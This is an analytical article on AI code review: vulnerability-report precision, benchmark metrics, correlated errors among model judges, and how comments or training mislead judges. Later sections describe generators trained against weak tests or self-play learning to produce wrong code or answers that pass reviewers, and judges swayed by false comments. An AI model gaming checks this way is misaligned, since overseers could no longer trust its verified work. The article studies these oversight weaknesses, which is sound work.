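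The confirmations are fairly strong evidence because the reviewers reproduce each problem before accepting it. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities across 281 of them, according to the company's dashboard as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes, so even accurate reports can arrive faster than maintainers can fix the problems.

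The model's severity ratings were less reliable than its reports of faults. Reviewers assessed 1,752 reports that the model had rated high or critical. They found 1,587 valid but kept a high or critical rating for only 1,094, or 62.4% of those assessed, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the valid reports. Help Net Security reports a similar result for 27 vulnerabilities that had received official public identifiers. The model's rating differed from the independent one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. Only one of the eight vulnerabilities it had rated critical kept that rating.

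One of those eight was in Temporal Server, which manages long-running tasks. Mythos Preview reported that an attacker could take control of other users' tasks. The maintainers rated the flaw low severity because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Such requirements depend on how people deploy the software, so a reviewer may be unable to learn them from the code, as with invariants.

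In April 2026, Anthropic said its contractors had agreed exactly with about 90% of the model's severity ratings in 198 reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*. In the May figures, exact agreement on the reports rated high or critical is at most 62.4%, so the first 198 were probably not typical. Anthropic's projection that its existing findings include nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities has the same weakness, because it applies the 62.4% to all 6,202 reports and so assumes that the unreviewed reports are like the reviewed ones.

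Precision also depends on how much reports are filtered before a person sees them. In a study by the security company Forescout, researchers tested and reviewed 312 candidate vulnerabilities in networking software and confirmed 99, or 32%. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80 more, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Validation therefore took about 15 minutes per candidate, or about 48 minutes per confirmed vulnerability.

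At the other extreme, security researchers at Unit 42 report that their automated system NOVA found 14,090 vulnerabilities, all of which the system itself validated. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) notes that Unit 42 has not named any of the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count. Only 85 of the findings matched public records. Just 8% belonged to categories that fuzzers handle well. If the rest are real, reading code finds many faults that crash-based testing would miss.

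A fix by the software's own developers is better evidence that a fault is real than a tool's validation. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Totals for open-source fixes are harder to verify. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project and couldn't reconcile the ledger's lists with its claimed total of 421 fixes. Some of the difference may come from fixes that developers made without a public notice.

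### ReviewBench and its reference list

A reviewer should catch more than security flaws. In October 2026, GitHub introduced *ReviewBench*, an open benchmark for code review in general. It contains 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories, in 19 programming languages. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, GitHub limited the share of tiny, single-file changes, which are common but leave little to review.

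To measure recall, GitHub needed a list of the problems in each change. It collected possible problems from human reviewers, later changes to the code, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged duplicates and assessed each problem against shared criteria. The resulting list is the benchmark's "golden set".

In *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, DeepSource, which also makes code-review software, describes trying to build a reference list automatically from past reviews and bug fixes. It found the results too noisy because reviewers disagreed and teams had different standards. Using several sources and a common standard should help with this problem. But even a carefully checked golden set omits faults that no person, tool or model noticed, so missing one of them doesn't lower a reviewer's score.

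A reviewer can also find a real fault that isn't in the golden set. ReviewBench's "grounded" precision counts only comments that match the set as correct, so this finding would lower the score. Its "augmented" precision also credits extra findings that an AI judge considers valid. This is partly circular, because one language model can mistakenly accept another's incorrect comments.

Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments. Forty match the golden set, 20 report other real faults, and 40 are wrong, so the true precision is 60%. Grounded precision, which counts only the matches, is 40%. If the AI judge accepts 25% of the wrong comments and rejects 10% of the correct ones outside the golden set, it accepts 10 wrong comments and 18 correct ones, so augmented precision is 68%. If it accepts 50% of the wrong comments instead, augmented precision rises to 78% for the same set of comments.

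GitHub limits the damage by using grounded recall as its main measure for comparing systems. Users can also rank the systems by a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

(1 + β²) × *P* × *R* ÷ (β² × *P* + *R*).

A higher β in the F-score gives more weight to recall. Suppose one reviewer has 75% precision and 40% recall, and another has 45% precision and 70% recall. The first scores higher when β is 0.5 (0.64 to 0.48), but the second scores higher when β is 2 (0.63 to 0.44). Which reviewer is better may therefore depend on how much the user minds false alarms.

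GitHub tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the benchmark with a budget of $3 per review. The best single-model setup caught 61.3% of the critical bugs that other reviewers and tools had helped identify, and the two models together caught 66.2%.

The company used these results and live experiments to design three levels of review for its Copilot product.

| Level | Method | Estimated share of issues found | Median cost |
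|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four reviewers, whose findings need enough votes | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three reviewers and one more to check their findings | 61% | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight reviewers across three models and one more to check | 67% | $7.90 |

Max finds 10 percentage points more of the issues than Lite but costs about 42 times as much. Balanced has the highest precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. Its checker can read files outside the change, which helps it remove false alarms. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but another file showed that the app already handled this. Voting is a cruder filter because it can discard a correct report of a bug that only one reviewer noticed.

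The recall estimates may be too high. In live use, GitHub measures recall by how much more human review a change needs, so a bug that both Copilot and the human reviewer miss would not lower Copilot's measured recall.

### What a clean review is worth

When a reviewer reports nothing, the code is less likely to contain a serious fault than it was before the review. How much less depends on the reviewer's recall, *r*, and on the probability of a fault before the review, *p*. If a change contains either one serious fault or none, and the reviewer raises no false alarms, the probability that a fault remains after a clean review is

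*p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*).

The table gives examples at recall levels close to those measured: 25% for Codex on Datadog's past incidents, 50% for Mythos 5's unaided review, 66% for the two models on ReviewBench, and 95% for Mythos 5's review when it knew the invariant.

| Reviewer's recall | Chance of a remaining fault if it was 5% before | Chance of a remaining fault if it was 30% before |
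|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8% | 24% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 18% |
| 66% | 1.8% | 13% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 2% |

A clean review is reassuring for a routine change that was probably fine before the review. For a risky change, a clean review from a reviewer with 66% recall still leaves about a one-in-eight chance of a serious fault, which is far too high for software that handles payments. The true chance may be higher, because the recall figures cover only faults that someone eventually found. Anthropic's figures also allow the reviewer three attempts at each bug, while a developer may run only one review.

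Mythos found only one security flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and it was minor. Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic* ("Mythos uncovered 23,000 vulnerabilities in a thousand projects, Anthropic claims") reports that curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, considered the excitement about the model mainly marketing and saw no evidence that it was much better at finding problems than earlier tools. But even a strong reviewer would find little in a project with few flaws left. Planting realistic bugs in curl and counting how many the model caught would help show whether the low count was due to the model or the code.

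Repeating a review can find more bugs, because separate runs of the same model can spot different ones. In *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, the web developer Lawson (2026) says that agents will find about as many bugs in a complex system as you ask them for. On this view, a review ends when the developer decides to stop. Lawson also describes how exhausting it is to work through the reports, and finds that agents left to fix every bug in a loop tend to make the code needlessly complicated.

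Repeated reviews probably have limits, though. Eight independent reviewers that each found only 30% of the issues would together find 94% of them. Copilot's Max level uses eight reviewers and finds an estimated 67%. Either its final check discards many real findings, or the reviewers tend to miss the same issues. If they miss the same issues, eight reviews that find nothing are much weaker evidence of correct code than eight independent reviews would be.

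A more promising approach is to make the reviewer list the rules it checked. Mythos 5's recall nearly doubled when it knew the invariant, so a review that finds no violation of a named rule is better evidence than one that simply finds no faults. Developers can also inspect the list for gaps. Someone reviewing the leap-year function might not notice the fault in the code, but could easily notice that the list had no rule about century years. Developers can then test or prove that the code follows the listed rules.

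## Whether the judge misses the same errors as the generator

A judge is most useful when it fails on different programs from the generator. Suppose a generator overlooks the century rule when it writes a leap-year function. A judge that overlooks the same rule is no help with this program, even if it is right about 95% of all programs. The user needs the judge to reject the generator's incorrect programs, and the judge's average accuracy may be a poor guide to how many of those it rejects.

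The same reasoning applies to a panel of judges. Suppose two judges each accept 20% of wrong programs. If their errors are independent, only 4% of wrong programs will pass both. If they accept the same wrong programs, each judge is just as accurate, but 20% will pass both and the second judge adds nothing.

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Few of these organizations can be relying on agents alone, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code. In addition, 74% said a person always or usually checks what the review tool flags. That check removes false alarms, but it can't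 catch a bug that both the generator and the reviewer missed.

### Three judges on the same wrong programs

Zhou measured the overlap on code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to LiveCodeBench problems in three separate runs, each of which produced about 70 wrong programs. Three models, including Qwen3-1.7B itself, then judged the programs.

| Judge | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted |
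|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (the generator) | 44.5% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.0% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 95% |

If the judges' errors were independent, the share of wrong programs that all three accept would be

0.445 × 0.600 × 0.257 ≈ 6.9%.

All three judges accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs (95% confidence interval 12.2% to 22.0%), 2.38 times the share expected if their errors were independent. That is about 34 of roughly 210 programs, instead of about 14. The share could not have exceeded 25.7%, because Qwen3-8B rejected the other 74.3%, so the result is about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

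Adding the two other judges to Qwen3-8B helps much less than their error rates suggest. If the three judges' errors were independent, the two would catch 73% of the wrong programs that Qwen3-8B accepts, but they caught only 36%. Requiring all three to accept a program would also raise the share of correct programs rejected from 5% with Qwen3-8B alone to at least 13%, the share that Gemma-3-12B rejects by itself.

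A judge from a different model family was not necessarily better. Gemma-3-12B, the only judge from outside the generator's family, accepted more of the wrong programs than the generator did. Zhou left Llama-3.1-8B off the panel because it accepted or rejected nearly everything, so the evidence on code covers only two families.

Judges' errors can overlap simply because some bugs are harder to detect than others, for human reviewers as well as language models. Suppose half of a generator's wrong programs have obvious bugs and half have subtle ones, and each of three judges accepts 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones, erring independently within each group. Each judge accepts 30% overall, so if their errors were independent across all the wrong programs, all three would accept 2.7%. Instead, all three accept 0.1% of the obvious ones and 12.5% of the subtle ones, which averages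 6.3%, or 2.3 times as many.

Zhou uses a general version of this example to argue that adding judges can't solve the problem. If every judge is almost certain to accept a sufficiently plausible program, the panel will almost certainly accept it too. This holds for any voting rule in which an extra acceptance never counts against a program. The proof is correct, but it applies only to programs that nearly every judge accepts. In the example, a panel of ten judges that required unanimity would accept only about one in a thousand of the subtle programs, though it would probably also reject many more correct programs than a single judge would.

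Training can push a generator toward programs that nearly every judge accepts. In a maths experiment, Zhou had judges from three model families grade Qwen3-4B's wrong answers before and after self-play, in which the model trained on its own verdicts.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
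| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |

Neither Llama nor Gemma was used in the training, but both accepted more of the new errors. Zhou then trained the generator to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, was not part of the reward, but the share of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 56% to 85%. A mixed panel is therefore safer for checking finished work than as a training reward.

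### How similar models' errors are outside code

Larger studies suggest that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, with 349 models on one and 71 on the other. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. None of these tasks involves code.

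On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models' errors matched by about 2 percentage points, less than a moderate rise in either model's accuracy did. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8, more than accuracy did.

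These figures may exaggerate how often judges would miss the same bugs. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and its writer may have chosen one to be tempting. Some answer keys also contain mistakes, and accurate models would then agree on a correct answer that the leaderboard marks as wrong. On the other hand, a judge of code only has to overlook the generator's mistake, which is easier than making the same mistake itself.

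A standard formula converts the average correlation *r* between judges' errors into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information. For *k* judges, it is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. The judges were sorting text into categories such as "contradiction", not checking code. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel is equivalent to more than five, because the equivalent number approaches 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8, as the panel grows.

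Hossain and colleagues also found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the judges' shared errors. A developer who uses a panel to choose between two code generators could make the same mistake by treating ten verdicts as independent evidence.

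### Self-verification and checking by another family

The best-known evidence for using a different model as the judge comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025). They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using each as both generator and judge. Their nine benchmarks covered logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, maths, common sense and academic knowledge, but not coding, so the results apply to code only by analogy.

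Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the judge also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 77% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points. Verifier gain predicted well what happened when the researchers had generators keep trying, up to ten times, until a judge accepted an answer.

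Verification gave the smallest gains when models judged their own answers, slightly larger gains when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and the largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer of the wrong answers from other families. Similarly, training Qwen3 models to reason raised their accuracy by 35 points on average and made them better judges of answers from other families, but reduced their gains from self-verification.

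Lu and colleagues found that the more a generator's answers resembled the judge's own, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. They attribute this to a bias toward familiar reasoning.

Another explanation is that strong models have already corrected their easier mistakes. The researchers searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older model families. Qwen3 has usually checked its wrong answers once already, so a second check by the same model might not find much.

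Judging another family can also produce larger gains simply because the generator is weaker. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from any judge, but it can add up to 40 points when it judges a generator that is right 60% of the time. When the strongest models judged other families, they were mostly judging weaker models, which make mistakes on easier problems.

Why a judge misses the generator's errors affects which judge to choose. If familiarity is the main problem, a judge from another family should help even if it is no stronger than the generator. If the remaining errors are hard to detect, the user needs a stronger judge from any family. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same generator's answers to equally capable judges from its own family and from others.

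### Pairs of models on code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested self-review and cross-family review on code. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run code and had to return a final program, which could be the unchanged draft.

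| Generator | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

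GPT-5.5's drafts did best when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them, and Claude's did worst when GPT-5.5 reviewed them. The reviewer's ability explains this better than its family does. Claude was the stronger programmer, and its review raised GPT-5.5's drafts to slightly below the level Claude reached by writing the programs itself. As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 did most of its damage by rewriting programs that already worked. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding running medians with one that failed the tests.

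GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own wrong drafts, so the generator and reviewer don't share all their errors even when they are the same model. Some of these fixes may have been luck, because a model that fails a problem once may solve it on a second attempt without identifying the error. Xiang and colleagues did not have GPT-5.5 start again without seeing its draft, which would have tested that possibility. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts produced 104 correct programs, only six more than GPT-5.5's own review. At least one of Claude's 26 fixes just removed formatting that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program.

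Claude's wrong drafts would be a better test of whether another family finds different errors, because GPT-5.5 is the weaker programmer, so greater skill couldn't explain any advantage it had. Each reviewer fixed three of the ten drafts. This shows no advantage for the other family, but ten drafts are too few to rule one out.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, counted the errors that reviewers detected rather than finished programs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52%, and the gap between this and the mixed pair's result could be due to chance. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from using GPT-5.4 rather than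 from combining two model families.

The result is limited evidence about code in particular. Only ten of the 30 items were programs, and on those Claude had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (40.7% versus 37.2%). An automatic matching program decided which errors each review had found, and Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output. The errors were also planted in passages that Claude had originally written without them, so they don't show whether Claude overlooks the kind of mistake it makes by accident.

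A model might also judge code more leniently because it appears to be its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes a test in which a model rates the same patch, presented either as a user's code or as the model's own earlier output. Any difference in the ratings must come from the apparent author, since the bugs are identical. Song made a rougher comparison and found little difference. Claude had an F1 of 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one. A new conversation can remove the sign of authorship, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

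### Mixed families in products

Companies have begun to sell cross-family review before this evidence is available. In April 2026, GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, which uses a model from a different family to review the work of its Copilot coding agent. In May, it extended the feature so that Claude could review sessions led by a GPT model, as well as the reverse.

According to *GitHub Copilot CLI Gets a Second Opinion*, GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, each working alone. The gain is useful, but it doesn't show that using a reviewer from a different model family was responsible, because the figure includes no comparison with an equally strong Claude reviewer.

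GitHub's ReviewBench results suggest that two leading models miss many of the same bugs. The best single model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and pairing Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6.1 Sol raised that to only 66.2%. A second reviewer whose misses were independent of the first's would have needed to catch only 13% of the bugs for that gain. Claude and GPT each catch far more than that, so either they find mostly the same bugs or the combined system discards many correct findings. The two models could also have shared a fixed budget, leaving each with less than it had when working alone.

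### Whether judges prefer code written by models

If judges overlook errors because the code resembles their own, they should be more lenient with model-written code than with human-written code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) appears to show this leniency. Eight older models, including GPT-4-turbo, wrote functions for problems taken from real Java and Python projects. The same models then judged all of these functions and the human-written solutions.

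Crupi and colleagues calculated the judge–truth gap (the share of functions that a judge accepts minus the share that pass their tests), which they call a "bias coefficient". On Java, the average coefficient across the eight judges was −0.37 for human-written code and between +0.32 and +0.42 for each model's code. The researchers conclude that judges underrate human code and overrate model code, perhaps because human code is less natural to the judges.

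The comparison is misleading because the two groups contain very different shares of correct code. The human-written functions were the benchmark's reference solutions, and the researchers had removed any that failed the tests. A judge can't overrate a set of functions that are all correct, so the coefficient for human code could never be above zero. The −0.37 means only that the judges rejected 37% of these functions. Much of the model-written code was wrong, so the judges could overrate it. A judge that accepted 63% of functions at random would also score −0.37 on the human code, but it would score +0.38 on a set in which 25% of functions were correct.

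Other figures in the study allow a fairer comparison for GPT-4-turbo, the best of the judges. It rejected 28% of all correct Java functions but 47% of the correct human-written ones, so it must have rejected fewer than 28% of the correct model-written ones. The coefficient by itself doesn't show this difference.

Judges may treat human and model code differently for reasons other than a preference for code that resembles their own. The human-written solutions cover every problem, while correct model-written functions exist only for problems that at least one model could solve, and those are probably easier to judge as well. Human solutions from real projects may also call other functions that the judge can't see. When Crupi and colleagues repeated their analysis using only functions without such outside dependencies, the judges were no more accurate. Missing context is therefore unlikely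 to explain most of the judges' errors, but it could still contribute to the difference between human and model code. The best test for such a preference would compare only problems for which both a person and a model had written a correct solution.

Judges sometimes react to how code is written. Researchers took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by renaming a variable or turning one type of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, but a judge this sensitive to style could easily favor the way models write.

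The judges showed little favoritism toward their own code. Only GPT-4-turbo was measurably more lenient with its own functions than with those of other models, and the researchers classed the effect as negligible.

Crupi and colleagues also examined the causes of a sample of wrong acceptances. In 37%, the judge missed incorrect behavior, such as the absence of a check that the task required. In 32%, the judge lacked information about other code that a correct solution needed to use, and in 27% the task description was ambiguous. In the last two groups, which make up more than half of the sample, the task description left out information the judge needed, and a judge from another family would lack it too. Giving the judge access to the whole project, or a list of its rules, could reduce these shared errors more than switching to another company's model.

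### A reviewer that shares the generator's model

OpenAI's experience with Codex is evidence against the strongest version of the concern, that a model can't usefully review its own code. Trębacz describes the reviewer and the generator as parts of the same model, yet authors act on the reviewer's comments slightly less often when Codex wrote the code (46%) than when a person did (53%).

These percentages don't measure how many errors the reviewer and generator share, because they are based only on the comments the reviewer made. Suppose Codex-written changes contain 100 bugs, and the reviewer misses 60 of them because it has the same weakness as the generator. If the reviewer makes 87 comments and 40 are correct, authors who act on every correct comment will change their code in response to 46% of the comments. The percentage would be the same if the reviewer had found 90 of the bugs and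 made 196 comments.

The recall experiment by Trębacz and colleagues is more relevant. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex-written code than in human-written code, perhaps because Codex had already removed its easier errors. The two results are compatible, since a reviewer can find many of the bugs in its own model's code and still find a smaller share of them than it would in someone else's code.

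A more decisive test would use bugs in Codex-written code that were found by people or through failures in production, without help from any model. Researchers could have Codex and an equally capable model from another family review the code, then count how many of the bugs missed by Codex were caught by the other model. If it caught most of them, the 47% of organizations that rely on agents to review their own code would have a good reason to switch, but if it caught only a few, adding a second family would provide little extra protection.

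## Whether comments and explanations can make wrong code pass

A judge may accept wrong code because it shares the generator's blind spots, but the text around the code can also mislead it. Most programs contain comments, notes for human readers that the computer ignores, and models often add an explanation to the code they write. With a comment about the century rule, the faulty leap-year function would still return true for 1900, but a judge might accept it because of the comment.

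Researchers have studied three ways that comments and explanations might lead a judge to accept wrong code. The text may have no bearing on correctness, such as a comment that an expert wrote the code. It may make a false claim about what the code does, such as a comment that the function returns false for 1900 when it doesn't. Or the generator may have learned to produce convincing answers because its training rewarded approval.

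### Cues unrelated to correctness

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested six changes that do not affect a program's behavior. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 AtCoder problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution, and removed the original comments from the solutions. Six models then judged the programs with and without each change, reasoning step by step before each verdict.

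A comment declaring the code correct increased the acceptance of wrong code the most. The table shows its effect on four of the judges for Python programs.

| Judge | Wrong programs accepted, without the comment | With it | Correct programs rejected, without the comment | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 20.3% | 11.9% |
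| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 35.8% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 51.0% | 16.7% |

The comment made the judges more lenient toward all programs, but it had little effect on how well they told correct programs from wrong ones. The average of the two error rates rose by about 2 points for GPT-4o and Gemini. It fell by about 2 points for Claude and 4 for Llama, which had been too strict.

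This kind of leniency can still do harm. Suppose Claude-3.5-Sonnet reviews 1,000 programs, of which 200 are wrong. If every program has the comment, Claude accepts 69 of the wrong ones instead of 39, but also 662 of the correct ones instead of 514. If only the wrong programs have it, Claude still accepts 30 more wrong programs but no more correct ones.

Most of the other cues had smaller effects. A comment that the programmer was a beginner changed accuracy by an average of 5.6 points, nearly always by making the models reject more programs. Replacing variable names with long random strings changed it by 4.3 points, usually by making them accept more, even though such names make code harder for people to read. A comment that an expert wrote the code had a small and inconsistent effect. Adding one unused function changed accuracy by 3.1 points in no consistent direction, but with the most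 padding the researchers tried, Gemini accepted 53% of wrong Python programs. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, put the cues in the judge's prompt rather than in the code. They took pairs from CodeJudgeBench and added a note about the two answers, for example that the first was a refined version of the second or had a more confident tone. The position of the correct program varied, so the same note favored the right choice in some trials and the wrong one in others. The table shows the results for choices between two programs.

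| Judge | Note favoring the first program | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | More confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Refined version | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |

With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first program about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. Without a note, this judge was barely better than guessing, so its ability to recognize correct code could do little to offset a note's effect. Qwen3-4B was a better judge, and the note about refinement raised or lowered its accuracy by only 9 to 10 points. A study that attached this note only to correct programs would have reported that it improved the judge's accuracy.

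The notes also mattered more when the choice was difficult. The note about refinement changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 2 to 3 points on easy pairs of repairs and by about 18 points on hard pairs. The effect remained even though the prompt told the judges to write their own answer first. Both judges chose the first answer less often when the note described it as longer and more detailed, even though that description sounds like praise.

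Zhao and colleagues also report large effects on a GPT model, but these figures look unreliable. For all 11 notes and all three kinds of task, the GPT model's change in overall accuracy matches Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places. Two different models would not match this closely by chance, so the table probably contains a mistake. Without the GPT results, the study's evidence comes from two small models, one of which gave its verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs.

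### False comments about what the code does

One of the six changes that Moon and colleagues tested was adding a false comment about the program's task. This mostly led judges to reject correct code. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of correct Java programs without the comments and 59.8% with them, the largest drop the researchers highlight. It also rejected more of the wrong programs, 78.5% instead of 63.3%. Both results make sense if the judge relied on the comments, because a program written for a different task should be rejected.

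Wrong code is more likely to pass if a false comment describes exactly what the task requires. The closest evidence comes from *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which asked 17 models 1,279 questions about what short Python programs would return for a given input, not whether the programs were correct. A judge often has to work out what a program returns to check whether the program is right.

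They added three kinds of false text, none of which affected what the programs returned. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| False text | Models answer immediately | Models reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Comments describing the code | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Similar messages that the program prints | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| A comment giving a wrong return value | 11.1 | 4.6 |

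Step-by-step reasoning helped most when comments gave false return values, probably because working out the answer shows that the comment is wrong. But some models worked out the right answer and then gave the comment's answer anyway. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traced a function that finds the longest alternating stretch in a list of numbers and correctly got a length of 4, but its final answer was 3, the value stated in a comment.

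In another case, GPT-4o correctly traced how a function filled a dictionary, but then answered that the function returned an empty one, matching a false comment. The model's written reasoning never mentioned the comments, so a developer who checked it would see the contradiction but not what caused it.

Names can mislead in the same way as comments. When Lam and colleagues replaced every name in the programs with a placeholder, accuracy fell by 8.2 points on programs from LeetCode solutions, whose functions had meaningful names, but by only 2.4 points on artificial programs whose functions were already called `f`. The models therefore seem to have relied partly on a function's name to predict what it returns. A judge that does this might assume a function called `is_leap_year` handles centuries correctly.

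Reasoning models varied widely in how much a misleading comment affected them. On the LeetCode programs, a comment with a wrong return value cut the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini from 100% to 71.6% at its high reasoning setting. More reasoning did not help o3-mini, which lost only 20 points at its low setting. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%, and QwQ-32B's from 99.0% to 97.9%, but both used more than twice as many tokens as they did without the comment. On four of the 479 problems, QwQ-32B kept rechecking its correct answer until it had produced more than 32,000 tokens.

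All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be much harder to mislead. But o3-mini was as accurate as DeepSeek-R1 on the original programs, so a model's general ability does not reliably predict how it handles false comments. A developer can test a judge directly by adding false comments to programs whose behavior is known.

### Training that rewards approval

Researchers wrote or generated the first two kinds of text to test the models. A generator might also learn to mislead without anyone intending it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to write programs and another to answer questions about long passages.

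Ten students with Python experience judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had 10 minutes for each program and could run it on inputs of their choice. The training raised the share of programs they approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. On problems the model got wrong both times, the students' false acceptance rate rose by 18.3 points.

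The programming model in this study was not trained on human approval, though the result is often taken to show that such training makes wrong code more convincing. The researchers had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly judged programs by trying two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

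The model learned to write programs that worked on simple inputs and could fail on harder ones. It also made fewer of the common errors that people look for, and its code became harder to read. The students tried simple inputs, saw the right outputs and approved the code. The experiment is good evidence that training with weak tests can produce code that gets past human reviewers, but not that generators learn to write persuasive comments.

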